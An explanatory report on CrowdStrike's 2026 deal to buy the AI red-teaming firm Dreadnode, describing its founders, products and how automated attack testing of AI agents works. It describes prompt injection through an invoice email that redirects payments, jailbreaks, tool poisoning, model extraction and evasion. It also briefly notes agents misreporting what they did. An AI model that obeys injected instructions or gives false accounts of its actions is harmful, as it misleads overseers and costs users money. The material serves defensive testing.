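# CrowdStrike's November 2026 agreement to acquire Dreadnode

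## The agreement and the terms needed to understand it

On 3 November 2026, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode, a startup that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems by attacking them. It announced the purchase of Fiddler AI, whose software records and explains what AI agents do, the same day. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email, databases or code, with limited human input. CrowdStrike (2026) said it was buying Dreadnode because automated testing of AI models, applications and agents would let customers find and fix weaknesses before putting those systems into use.

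CrowdStrike announced its deals to acquire Dreadnode and Fiddler at Fal.Con Europe, its conference in Barcelona, almost certainly on Tuesday, 3 November. *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (dpa-AFX, 2026) and *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) both date the announcements to Tuesday, and Alspach also places the keynote by CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, on that day. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) dates them to Monday, which would be 2 November.

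CrowdStrike, based in Austin, Texas, sells subscriptions to Falcon, a security platform to which it adds products as modules. CrowdStrike says Falcon protects endpoints (devices such as laptops and servers), cloud workloads, identities and data. The usual measure of such a business is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions. CrowdStrike (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $5.25 billion at the end of January 2026, and by the end of October it had grown to $6.26 billion.

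CrowdStrike did not yet own Dreadnode when it set out its plans for the company. It intends to add Dreadnode's technology to Falcon Guardian, its product that finds, checks and protects the AI agents inside a company. Deutscher (2026) adds in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that Guardian will draw on Dreadnode's findings to recommend security improvements. Dreadnode's staff are to join CrowdStrike's Cyber Superintelligence Lab. Kurtz also told the conference that the results of Dreadnode's tests would strengthen SafeMind, a set of AI models for attack and defense that CrowdStrike had unveiled in September.

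### Price, payment and status

CrowdStrike did not disclose what it is paying. The commonly cited figures, $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, come from a Wall Street Journal report. Otto, Alspach and Deutscher all took them from the Journal, so their accounts do not independently confirm them.

The form of payment is more certain. Otto reports that CrowdStrike expects to pay mostly in cash and the rest in its own stock, which the recipients get over time as they meet certain conditions. Buyers often use this arrangement, called vesting, to keep founders and engineers from leaving after the deal. The payment mix probably provides little information about Dreadnode in particular, since CrowdStrike also said it would pay for Seraphic, a browser security company it bought earlier, "predominantly in cash".

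CrowdStrike expects both deals to close in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year 2027, which ends on 31 January 2027. Both still need the standard approvals. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that either had closed.

CrowdStrike's third-quarter results, which might have confirmed the price, came out on 23 November. secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing on those results, does not mention Dreadnode or a price for it. The summary gives quarterly revenue of $1.58 billion, as does 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026), and cash and equivalents of $5.37 billion at the end of October. If the Journal is right, Dreadnode costs less than 2% of that cash, or under six days of revenue, so CrowdStrike may never report the purchase separately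 in its accounts.

Soon after agreeing to buy Dreadnode, CrowdStrike announced along with its results that it would buy Zscaler, a network security rival, for about $43.9 billion, more than 450 times the reported price of Dreadnode. The combined company would have about $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion amid turbulent threat environment* (Jones, 2026). CrowdStrike is paying for Zscaler entirely in shares, so that deal does not reduce the cash available to buy the two startups.

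### An agent that reads email and pays bills

A customer example is the easiest way to understand what Dreadnode sells. Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The firm gives the agent a login to the accounts mailbox, a list of suppliers that the agent keeps up to date, and a tool for making payments. It also writes a standing instruction not to make any payment above $5,000 without a manager's approval.

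When an employee types a request to pay the week's invoices, the language model receives it together with the standing instruction and a description of each tool. Some of the text the model produces in reply is a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and the details to go with it. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call. For example, it opens the mailbox and adds the emails it finds to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another call, and the cycle repeats until the invoices are paid. To pay an invoice, the model only writes out an amount and an account number, and the software makes the payment. In many systems, the tools reach the agent through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

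Now suppose the employee is dishonest and wants the agent to send him $20,000. He words his request so that the approval rule seems not to apply, perhaps by describing an invented situation, and the model issues the payment. His request is a jailbreak, which is user input that gets a model to break its own rules.

A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if they came from its user. Here the employee is honest, and the attacker is someone else, who needs no login. The attacker emails the firm a $3,000 invoice that also contains instructions for the agent to send the payment to the attacker's account. When the agent opens the mailbox, it follows those instructions.

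The weakness arises in the cycle just described because the firm's instruction, the employee's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text, one after another. Developers can label the parts and train the model to treat emails as material to work on rather than as orders, but the training only makes the right behavior likely. If a chatbot with the same weakness gave a bad answer, a person might notice before acting on it. The agent has a payment tool, so it may send the money before anyone checks.

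The usual defense is a guardrail, a filter or rule that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks anything forbidden. CrowdStrike already offered guardrails before it agreed to buy Dreadnode. When it announced its purchase of Pangea, it described technology that inspects prompts, responses and agent activity, stops malicious prompts and prevents risky tool calls.

The firm could put one guardrail on incoming email, to catch text that looks like instructions to a machine, and another on the payment tool, to refuse any account that is not on the supplier list. An attacker can try to evade the email filter by rewording the message, but rewording does not affect the payment rule. However, the payment rule also delays payments to honest new suppliers, and it is only as reliable as the list, which the agent itself maintains. It is hard to tell by inspection whether the two guardrails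 together would stop a determined attacker, so someone has to test them by trying to get past them.

### Why ordinary testing misses these faults

Software companies have tested their products for decades, which raises the question of why agents would need a new kind of test. In a conventional test, the tester picks an input, writes down the correct output and checks that the program produces it. A security test also looks for known kinds of flaw, such as a missing password check or a user account that can open files it should not.

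In the $3,000 invoice example, the agent logged in to the mailbox with a valid password and called the payment tool, which the firm had approved for this purpose. The amount was below the limit, and the tool sent it to the account number in the call. Each component met its specification, and the log records an authorized payment. The only error was the choice of account, which isn't written in any line of code and came from the model's processing of one email.

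Otto makes the general point that traditional security testing was built for code that behaves predictably, whereas an agent with valid credentials and approved tools can still make bad decisions, ignore instructions or report work it never completed. AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, makes a related argument about monitoring, which Alspach quotes. He considers the hardest case to be an agent that behaves abnormally without breaking any business rule, because tools that look for policy breaches then have "no violation to catch". Shipley was promoting a product that detects such behavior, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat, but the invoice example does not depend on it.

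Two other properties of language models make them harder to test. A firm cannot list every email that a stranger might write, the way it can list the valid inputs to a payment form. A model may also respond differently to the same email each time, because its output is usually drawn at random from a range of likely continuations. Ignoring a hidden instruction once therefore does not show that an agent will ignore it again.

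For this reason testers report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a goal defined in advance. In a hypothetical test where the goal is a payment to the wrong account and 3 of every 100 malicious emails achieve it, the rate is 3%. If each email has the same chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 50 of them has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). A 3% rate would look excellent in a spam filter, but it is poor protection for a bank account. Real attackers also change their emails based on the results of earlier attempts, rather than sending the same one 50 times.

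Ordinary testing is still useful for agents. A conventional test could show that the agent's login opens mailboxes it doesn't need, or that the payment tool doesn't enforce the payment limit itself. Fixing such flaws reduces the damage a misdirected agent can do, whatever the model outputs. MCP servers are also programs with ordinary bugs, and Deutscher notes that Dreadnode looks for vulnerabilities in them as well as in the agents that use them.

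### AI red teaming and offensive AI

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. For example, the invoice firm might hire someone to send its agent malicious emails in a trial account with no real money. The attacker could type each email by hand or have a program generate thousands. The service CrowdStrike wants from Dreadnode is automated and runs more than 100 attack methods, by the companies' count, against a customer's models and agents.

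Offensive AI is a different but easily confused idea. It means AI used to attack ordinary computer systems or other AI systems, with or without the owner's consent. A criminal who uses a language model to break into a hospital's network is using offensive AI, and so is a security firm that does the same thing at the hospital's request.

CrowdStrike's Agentic Adversary Emulation, launched on the Wednesday of the same conference, is offensive AI but not AI red teaming, because it tests a consenting customer's whole organization rather than an AI agent. Alspach describes it as using offensive AI to test how an attacker could combine several weaknesses to reach an organization's most important assets. A SafeMind model called Red Tempest looks for possible attack routes. CrowdStrike then produces patches, configuration changes or new detections to close them, and Red Tempest runs again to check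 that the fixes work.

The two overlap when one AI system attacks another with the owner's permission. For example, a language model might write the malicious emails for the invoice firm's trial, read the agent's responses and adjust the next attempt.

Dreadnode works both on AI models that break into computer networks and on attacks against AI agents. A model that breaks into networks well has shown skill with passwords, misconfigured servers and flawed code. Getting an AI agent that handles invoices to misread an email takes a different skill, so a high score on network break-ins is weak evidence that a model can do it. Neither score measures how much safer a customer's agent is after testing, because that depends on what the customer then repairs.

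## Dreadnode's founders, funding and products

Dreadnode's founders, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, were attacking machine-learning systems and using machine learning in their own attacks several years before they started the company. Around 2019 they worked together at a security consultancy that did penetration testing, in which clients paid it to break into their networks. The main source for this period is *Dreadnode*, an interview with both men that the venture capital firm Decibel published when it invested in them, so the account of their motives is their own.

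Pearce grew up in rural Kentucky and Landers in a small town in Utah. At the consultancy, they increasingly found machine-learning systems in clients' networks and began to research what this meant for their work. They concluded that such systems were both a new target and a new tool. To explore the second idea, they built models to predict the next command an attacker would type, to search for paths through a network, and to detect from a machine's running programs whether it was a sandbox, an isolated computer that defenders use to study malicious software. They admit that these projects had no obvious payoff, but say the potential became clear when OpenAI released its early language models GPT-1 and GPT-2.

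Pearce went on to lead AI red teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA, Craig says in *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security*, a podcast episode with Pearce as a guest. Landers was vice president of research at NetSPI, a penetration-testing company, according to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*. Decibel credits the pair with building or strengthening AI red teams at Microsoft, NVIDIA and a number of Fortune 500 companies, but does not specify what each did.

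Pearce and Landers founded Dreadnode in 2023, according to OODA Loop's company profile, *Dreadnode*. They told Decibel that each advance in AI had increased the need for companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google to test what their systems could do in an attack. They also argued that if they did not explore how to use AI for attacks, someone with worse intentions would. Security researchers often give this reason for building attack tools. The argument is strongest when defenders get the results first and can act on them.

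### Proof Pudding: copying an email filter

The founders' best-known early work, which they called Proof Pudding, was an attack on an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter used machine learning to give each incoming email a score that helped decide whether it was spam, and it wrote scores into the email's normally hidden header. Some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with this header attached, so outsiders could see how the filter had scored their emails.

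With enough emails and their scores, an attacker can train a second model to predict the score of any new email, which researchers call model extraction. The copy can work differently inside as long as it gives similar scores. The attacker can query it as often as he likes without Proofpoint noticing, and learn which words raise or lower the score. He can then write a malicious email that the real filter is likely to accept, which researchers call evasion.

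Pearce and Landers did this work in 2019, and a talk at the security conference DerbyCon covered it that year. On 30 March 2020 the US standards agency NIST published *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry for the flaw in its vulnerability database. The entry confirms that outsiders could build a "copy-cat" model from the exposed scores and use it to write emails that scored better. NIST filed the flaw under "incorrect comparison", a category for code that compares two things wrongly. That category fits poorly because the problem was exposing the scores to outsiders, which would be a flaw even if the filter had calculated every score correctly.

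The attack's potential harm is less clear. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says the researchers got past the live filter, and the founders told Decibel that their method lacked academic rigor "but it worked". Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that every version of Email Protection was affected but disputes the impact. It says the copied score was an intermediate one that did not block spam directly, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would go out of date, though perhaps slowly if most of the scoring stayed the same.

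Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. The security company Positive Technologies lists it at 4.3, or medium, on an older version of the same scale (*PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection*, 2020). Proofpoint had a commercial reason to understate the flaw's severity, and the founders later had one to overstate it. Proof Pudding is good evidence that outsiders could copy a commercial filter, but without a published count of malicious emails that got through, it is weak evidence that many customers were in danger.

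The case probably shaped Dreadnode in two ways. First, the attackers needed only the filter's responses to what they sent, not Proofpoint's code or a login. Dreadnode's current product can test customers' machine-learning systems from the outside in the same way, and extraction and evasion are two of the four kinds of attack it runs against models that classify or predict. Second, the filter was itself a security product, and its maker had apparently not tested whether someone could copy it. The founders told Decibel that they still doubted such testing was common, and Dreadnode's business depends on companies paying for it.

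### The Series A and the customers

In February 2025 Dreadnode raised $14 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. SecurityWeek names the investors as Decibel, Next Frontier Capital, In-Q-Tel, Sands Capital and Indie VC. OODA Loop identifies Decibel as the lead investor and adds Aviso Ventures and the entrepreneur Jon Oringer. The $14 million is about a seventh of the price CrowdStrike is reportedly paying. Dreadnode did not disclose its valuation at the time of the round, so the investors' profit can't be calculated from these figures.

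In-Q-Tel invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, so its participation suggests that at least one of them was interested in the technology, but doesn't show that any of them bought it. On an earlier version of its home page, *Advancing the state of offensive security*, Dreadnode said it worked closely with government agencies, safety institutes, enterprises and companies that build the most advanced AI models. This claim is hard to check because, according to OODA Loop, Dreadnode does not publicly name its clients. There are no reliable public figures for its revenue or number of employees.

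### Crucible: practice for people

Crucible, Dreadnode's first product, lets people practice attacking AI systems. It probably launched around March 2024 or earlier, because Ecosyste.ms' catalog entry *Resources for the Crucible CTF Platform* dates a set of supporting files to that month.

A user picks a challenge and receives the address of a running AI model and a key for sending it requests. The user then attacks the model to obtain a "flag", typically a hidden piece of text that proves the attack worked. Security trainers have long used such "capture the flag" contests to teach people to break into ordinary computers. According to Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible*, the challenges range from easy to hard, and public competitions have also been based on them.

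The challenges cover extraction and evasion, the techniques used in Proof Pudding, as well as prompt injection, model inversion (working backward from a model's outputs to the data it learned from) and poisoning (tampering with that data before training). By the time of the Decibel interview, thousands of people had taken part, and Dreadnode had collected about 10 million data points on how they attacked the models. The total is hard to interpret because the founders did not define a data point, but the data gave Dreadnode a record of real attempts that few competitors could easily reproduce.

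### Strikes: agents that attack computer systems

With the Series A money, Dreadnode set out to develop and sell two more products, Strikes and Spyglass. The founders described the difference to Decibel as one between hacking "with" AI and hacking "on" AI.

Strikes is for hacking with AI. At launch, Dreadnode described it as a training ground where customers could put an AI agent into a realistic attack scenario and measure how well it did. An AI developer might use Strikes to test whether a new model can break into a company network before deciding how widely to release it. SecurityWeek writes that Dreadnode and its investors expected such testing to make models more resilient, although skill at attacking does not necessarily make an agent resistant to attack.

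Strikes later also included ready-made agents. *Dreadnode Offensive Security Agents*, a CybersecTools product listing, describes it as a library of agents that customers can use in their own systems, with tools for building and evaluating new ones. Some of the agents look for flaws in programs and write code to exploit them. Others help a human red team control machines it has already broken into.

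In June 2026, five months before the sale, Dreadnode released tools that help an agent analyze compiled programs, for which the source code may not be available. They replaced a Windows-only set and also handle the program formats used on Linux and macOS (Dreadnode, *Binary analysis capability replaces windows-reversing with cross-platform PE/ELF/Mach-O support*, 2026).

### Spyglass and the AI red-teaming platform

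Spyglass let customers try to hack AI models, either during development or after launch. They could send a model a series of prompts, score the responses and look for patterns in the failures. Dreadnode first offered it only to selected partners. The AI red-teaming platform that CrowdStrike plans to add to Falcon Guardian seems to have grown out of Spyglass, since it does the same job with much less manual work.

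A customer tells the platform which system to attack and what bad behavior to look for. In the earlier invoice example, the firm would name its invoice agent as the target and a payment to an unapproved account as the behavior. An AI agent then picks an attack, sets up the test and scores the responses, according to Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*. The target can be a language model, an application, an agent, a group of agents, an MCP server or an older kind of machine-learning system, such as a spam filter.

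The platform saves the prompts, responses and scores from each test, and a dashboard combines the results of all tests, according to Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*. Deutscher reports that the platform also ranks the problems it finds by severity, so that customers can fix the most urgent first. Otto adds that it matches the problems to widely used standards, including the nonprofit OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications and NIST's framework for managing AI risks. This makes it easier for a company to show auditors what it tested.

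Dreadnode promotes its platform mainly as a way to save time. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers wrote that testers were spending weeks assembling attacks, ways of varying them and methods of scoring the results, and had to rebuild the whole setup when it did not work. They say their agent cuts this to hours. All three work at Dreadnode, so this is a seller's claim about its own product. It is plausible, since much of the work they describe is writing code that connects existing tools, which AI agents now do well. But faster preparation only improves security if testers use the time saved to find more faults or if customers test more often.

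The number of attacks is another selling point, but the companies give different figures. Otto and Deutscher both cite more than 100 methods, while CrowdStrike advertises "more than 50 attack techniques" on its website. Both could be true if the larger figure includes variations of the same attack, or if CrowdStrike plans to offer only some of the methods. The count is a poor measure of quality because many of the attacks could exploit the same weakness.

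### Open-source tools and the move to automation

Dreadnode also gives away some of its software, including two tools that OODA Loop describes. Rigging is a library for building AI agents that lets programmers connect a model to tools, run several agents together and record what each one does. Dyana checks files from outside sources, such as an AI model downloaded from the internet. It opens a file in a sandbox and records which other files that file accesses, how much memory it uses and whether it tries to contact other computers. This can expose malicious code before a company runs the file on an important machine.

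Over about two years, Dreadnode shifted its emphasis from training people to building software that carries out attacks itself. The founders had planned for this, telling Decibel they wanted to offer everything from education to "fully autonomous operations". The company's earlier home page still gave practice challenges as much space as offensive agents and AI red teaming. When Dreadnode launched version 2.0 of its platform, it described itself in *ai infrastructure for the security stack* as a supplier of infrastructure for building, evaluating and running security agents. The new platform includes Worlds, which generates artificial company networks and records of activity in them that customers can use to train models.

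The sale may change how customers use Dreadnode's technology. Craig, summarizing the podcast, contrasts Dreadnode with startups that sell "AI-in-a-box" and describes its mission as helping clients build their own capabilities. CrowdStrike plans to put the red-teaming technology inside a finished product, which should suit companies without AI specialists but may give expert users less room to adapt it.

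### Who led the company

An OODA Loop profile written after the Series A lists Pearce as Dreadnode's chief executive and Landers as its chief technology officer. By November 2026, Brad Palm was chief executive, and Otto quotes him in that role. Palm had previously been chief operating officer, the title given in The Org's undated profile, *Brad Palm*.

Palm was a combat engineer officer in the US Marine Corps and earned a master's degree in computer science from the Naval Postgraduate School. Craig also describes him as a former red team leader. He later studied business at Dartmouth's Tuck School, taught at the University of San Diego and held senior roles at Pathfynder and Ascent Solutions.

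Palm therefore took over between early 2025 and November 2026, but there is no known public explanation of exactly when or why. The founders may have stayed at Dreadnode, since both Pearce and Landers listed it as their employer in the May 2026 paper. Pearce may have moved from management to research.

Neither Otto nor Deutscher reports which staff have agreed to move to CrowdStrike, so it is also unclear whether either founder will go.

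## How automated attack testing of an AI agent works

An automated attack test searches for a successful attack by trial and error. A program writes an attack, sends it to the target, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next attack. It repeats this until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Dheekonda and colleagues point out that the same cycle applies whether the target is a language model or an image classifier. The details below come mostly from Dreadnode's documentation, which is good evidence of how the company designed its software but not of how well the software works.

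The invoice agent described earlier can serve as an example target. The firm wants to know whether a stranger's email could get the agent to pay the wrong account.

### Defining the target and the forbidden outcome

Someone at the firm first has to turn this worry into a goal that a program can check. "The agent pays an account that is not on the supplier list" is a much better goal than "the agent behaves unsafely", which is so vague that two people could look at the same log and disagree about whether it happened. In its tutorial, Dreadnode similarly advises setting a goal specific enough for a scorer to determine whether the attack worked.

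The firm also has to connect the agent to the testing software. According to Dreadnode's *Agentic Red Teaming Overview*, the software can test any web service that accepts a message and returns the agent's reply and a record of the tools the agent called and the details it passed to them. Without that record, the tester sees only the agent's reply, and an agent can write that it rejected an invoice it actually paid.

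A badly chosen goal can invalidate the test. The firm's goal is flawed because the agent itself maintains the supplier list. If a malicious email gets the agent to add the attacker's account to the list and then pay it, the test will record the payment as legitimate. Running more attacks would not reveal this mistake, since the software checks only for the outcome that the firm specified. A better goal would compare each payment with a copy of the list that the agent cannot edit.

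The test environment can also cause errors. The firm cannot let a tester send real money to strangers, so it needs a copy of the agent with a fake payment tool. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes MiDojo, a program that puts fake tools between an agent and outside systems, for instance by imitating an MCP server, so that the agent itself doesn't have to change. Even with a careful copy, the test will overstate the danger if the fake tool accepts payments to new accounts at once but the firm's bank holds them for a day. The test will also miss every attack that needs a tool the real agent has but the copy lacks.

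### Where an attack can enter

Testing a chatbot mostly means sending it messages and checking the replies for harmful content, while testing an agent means checking for harmful actions. Dreadnode describes this as scoring "actions, not words". An agent's replies may not match its actions. The invoice agent could say it cannot help and still pay an attacker $3,000, or it could promise to pay and never call the payment tool, in which case the firm loses nothing.

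An agent also has more points of entry. Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent* lists three places where the software can insert an attack: the message to the agent, the output of a tool, and a message from one agent to another. The stranger in the invoice example has no login, so his attack has to arrive in the email that the mailbox tool returns. A firm that tested only direct messages would learn what a dishonest employee could do, and might wrongly assume that the results also applied to strangers. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends identifying the likely attackers before designing any attacks, which should prevent this mistake.

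Tool permissions determine how far an attack can go. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an agent that posts a company's database login tokens in a public comment thread, using only approved tools and the privileges the company gave it. Permissions to read the database and to post comments might each look reasonable alone, so testers must look for harmful sequences of tool calls as well as harmful single calls. Trend Micro also reports that users had downloaded the vulnerable MCP software behind this scenario more than 100,000 times, though the download count doesn't establish how many companies ran it with real data.

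An attack on an agent with memory may take effect days later. The supplier list is a simple kind of memory. An email could change it on Monday, and the agent might not pay the false account until Friday. A tester who resets the agent after every attempt, which is otherwise good practice, would miss the payment.

MCP servers are a less obvious point of entry. A server returns each tool's output and also supplies a written description of the tool, which the model processes with the rest of its input. Whoever controls the server can hide instructions in a description (tool poisoning) or write one that changes how the agent uses a different tool (tool shadowing). They can also change a tool after the customer has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. Testing before launch cannot catch a rug pull directly, because the harmful version does not exist yet. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic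 Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* warns that one compromised server can affect every agent connected to it.

### The main families of attack

The next step is to generate attacks, in this case malicious emails, from the goal and the point of entry. The simplest strategy uses fixed templates, which are stored prompts with the goal filled in. They take little compute to produce and are identical every time, so they are useful for comparing two versions of an agent. However, developers can obtain the same templates and train their models against them, so an agent may resist every template and still be vulnerable to a small variation.

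Attacks over several turns start with harmless requests and escalate gradually. In one, Crescendo, the software also backs up and tries another path when the target refuses, according to Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building and testing agents. Such attacks work better against a chatbot than against an agent that handles each email separately. Still, a criminal posing as a supplier could exchange several ordinary emails with the invoice agent before sending the one that contains the attack.

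Other strategies use a second language model to write the attacks. After each failure, this model receives the attack and the target's response and writes a new version. Two well-known examples in Dheekonda and colleagues' catalog are PAIR, which refines its prompts in a simple loop, and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which develops several branches and drops the weak ones. The quality of the test depends on the attacking model. If that model writes unconvincing emails or drifts from the goal, every attempt will fail and the agent will look safer than it is.

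In a search guided by a score, the software rates each attack with a number instead of a yes or no, so it can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. In Dreadnode's example, an agent can read files and send email. An attack gets one point if the agent reads a file and another if it sends an email to the attacker. The software keeps the highest-scoring attacks and varies their wording and order. In the invoice test, the firm might give partial credit when the agent drafts a payment to the attacker and full credit when it sends one. A poorly chosen score misdirects the search. If the firm gave points whenever a reply mentioned the attacker's invoice, the software would collect emails that lead the agent to discuss the invoice at length but never pay it.

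Many attacks combine these methods. Dreadnode can also alter any attack before sending it, for example by translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. It lists more than 600 such alterations, which it calls transforms. Dheekonda and colleagues explain that developers train most models for safety mainly on ordinary English text, so a request that fails in plain English may succeed in another form. If the target cannot decode an encoded message, the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's defenses, and Dreadnode tells users to treat such failures as inconclusive.

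Dreadnode offers an adaptive campaign called ATLAS for testing agents. ATLAS first probes the target and estimates the strength of six kinds of defense, such as tool restrictions and memory protection. It then picks one of eight attack modes, runs it and updates its estimates. Automatic selection may still pick a poor attack for the target. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally compared their red-teaming agent's choices with those of human experts.

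### What "more than 100 attack strategies" covers

Dreadnode's count of its attack strategies more than doubled during 2026. In May, Dheekonda and colleagues counted just over 45, of which 41 target language models, four target older kinds of model and one mixes text, images and sound. Dreadnode's *Attacks Reference* now gives a total of more than 100, but its two main categories of jailbreak still contain 41 attacks. Much of the growth seems to have come from attacks that need a model's internal weights, of which the reference names 14, and from attacks on classifiers, such as copying a model or working out which records it was trained on.

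Little of this growth helps the invoice firm, which probably rents its model from a developer and cannot see the weights. It could only run the weight-based attacks on a freely available model and hope the results carried over. Its agent is also not a classifier. The reference table lists only three attacks specifically for agents. This somewhat understates the coverage, because the table omits ATLAS and the multi-step tool attack described above, and testers can also use many of the jailbreaks against an agent.

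A buyer can infer from the count that Dreadnode has already programmed a wide range of known techniques, work that would take a company's own staff a long time. But some of the techniques overlap. Seven of the 14 weight-based attacks have names that indicate they are related to a single method, GCG. A buyer may also run only a few of the attacks. Dreadnode suggests running anywhere from two attacks with about 50 queries to eight attacks with 2,000 or more. Dheekonda and colleagues also accept that no fixed catalog can include attacks not yet invented. A buyer would learn more by asking which attacks ran against its own agent, and how many times through each point of entry.

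### Running the attempts

The test runs the attacks against the copy of the agent, and Dreadnode logs each attempt step by step. Some errors at this stage are mundane. A dropped connection can look like a refusal, or one attempt can affect the next. For example, if attempt 12 gets the attacker's account onto the supplier list, attempt 13 may succeed with an email that would otherwise have failed.

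By default, Dreadnode's command-line tool runs an attack for at most 15 rounds and stops early if a score reaches 0.9 out of 1. This stopping rule is an efficient way to find out whether a fault exists, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the attack would work.

Dreadnode's multi-step attack also repeats each successful attack from a fresh start and keeps it only if it works again. This filters out flukes, but also real faults that occur rarely. An email that works one time in 20 will fail the repeat 95% of the time, even though a criminal may need only one payment.

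### Scoring by a fixed check or by a judge model

The scorer uses the log to sort the attempts into successes and failures. For the invoice test, a fixed check is enough. A few lines of code can compare the account number in each completed payment with the protected copy of the supplier list. The check is fast, gives the same answer every time and is unaffected by how persuasive an email is.

The firm has to write a rule that separates harmful payments from honest ones. Dreadnode supplies a check for one of its practice environments that counts a transfer as harmful if the money leaves the organization's own accounts. That check would not work here because it would also flag payments to honest suppliers, who are all outside the organization. Without a rule, the software counts any use of a tool on the danger list as harmful, which would also include honest payments.

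A fixed check also misses harms its author did not anticipate. For example, a check on account numbers would not trigger if an email got the agent to pay a real supplier twice, or to split a $9,000 invoice into two payments below the approval limit.

To test for data leaks without exposing a real secret, testers can use a honeytoken, a unique but worthless value that stands in for one. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* describes how the software searches for this value, including several encoded forms of it, in the agent's output and tool calls. A match shows that the agent can leak data, but not that it would leak every other kind of data.

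Many goals, such as getting the agent to give suppliers misleading advice, have no such simple test. For these, testers use a judge model, another language model that receives the conversation and a scoring guide and returns a score, often between 0 and 1. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* explains that the toolkit scores all its attacks this way because a free-form conversation has no single string to search for.

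Judge models make mistakes that fixed checks do not. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that these models can invent details, overestimate severity and count partial compliance as a full success. They can also be inconsistent, so Dreadnode recommends trying them first on responses whose correct scores are already known. Dreadnode's *Scorers Reference* lists an option to combine several judges, which helps if they make different errors. In the command-line tool, the default judge is the same model that writes the attacks, so any weakness in that model will affect both jobs. The judge also processes the attacker's text, so an injection there could change the score.

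When successful attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose 5 of 1,000 malicious emails lead to a wrong payment. A judge that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the failed attacks will report about 15 successes, 10 of them false. The measured success rate is then 1.5%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

ATLAS combines the two methods. For goals that require an action, an attempt counts only if the judge gives it a high score and a dangerous tool ran. This should remove most false alarms, but the software will not report a real theft if the judge gives it a low score. ATLAS drops the tool requirement for some goals, such as planting false information in an agent's memory. For the payment goal, the fixed check alone seems better. The firm could still use a judge model to search the log for harms the check does not cover.

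### What an attack success rate means

Testers use the scores to calculate an attack success rate, but they can get very different rates from the same log. In Dreadnode's tutorial, the software tries five versions of an attack that asks a Llama model for malicious code. Four succeed, so Dreadnode reports a rate of 80%. Those four used five attempts in total, while the failed version used 70. Dreadnode's *Case Study* defines the rate on the company's dashboard by attempt, and by that definition the rate would be 5 out of 75, or about 7%. The failed version used a cipher that the model could not decode. If the tester excludes that version as inconclusive, the rate is 100%.

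Test results depend on both the number of tries allowed and how successes are counted. In *Knowing what not to attack*, the security training company OffSec distinguishes between an attack that works at least once in eight tries and one that works reliably across eight. An attack with a 50% chance of working on each try has a 99.6% chance of working at least once in eight tries, but only a 0.4% chance of working all eight times.

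The rate per email is the most useful figure for the invoice firm, because the firm can combine it with a guess about how many emails an attacker might send. If each email independently succeeds at rate *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* emails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true rate is 0.5%, an attacker who sends 200 emails has a chance of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance would have to send about 600.

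The firm, however, has to estimate the true rate from the test. Suppose it makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one payment. If the true rate were 0.5%, all 300 attempts would fail about 22% of the time.

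These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true. Testing software often sends many variations of the same idea, and these tend to fail together. If the firm's 300 emails are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, the test may be little more informative than 30 independent attempts. With 30 attempts and no successes, the upper limit is nearly 10% instead of 1%.

Real attackers also break the assumption in another way, because they adapt. A criminal who sees which invoices the agent pays, and how it replies to the others, can write better emails, which raises his chance of success from one attempt to the next. If he learns enough to raise it from 0.5% to 5%, another 20 emails give him a 64% chance, about the same as 200 emails at the original rate. The formula can also overstate his chances, because the agent may ignore all 200 copies of the same bad email.

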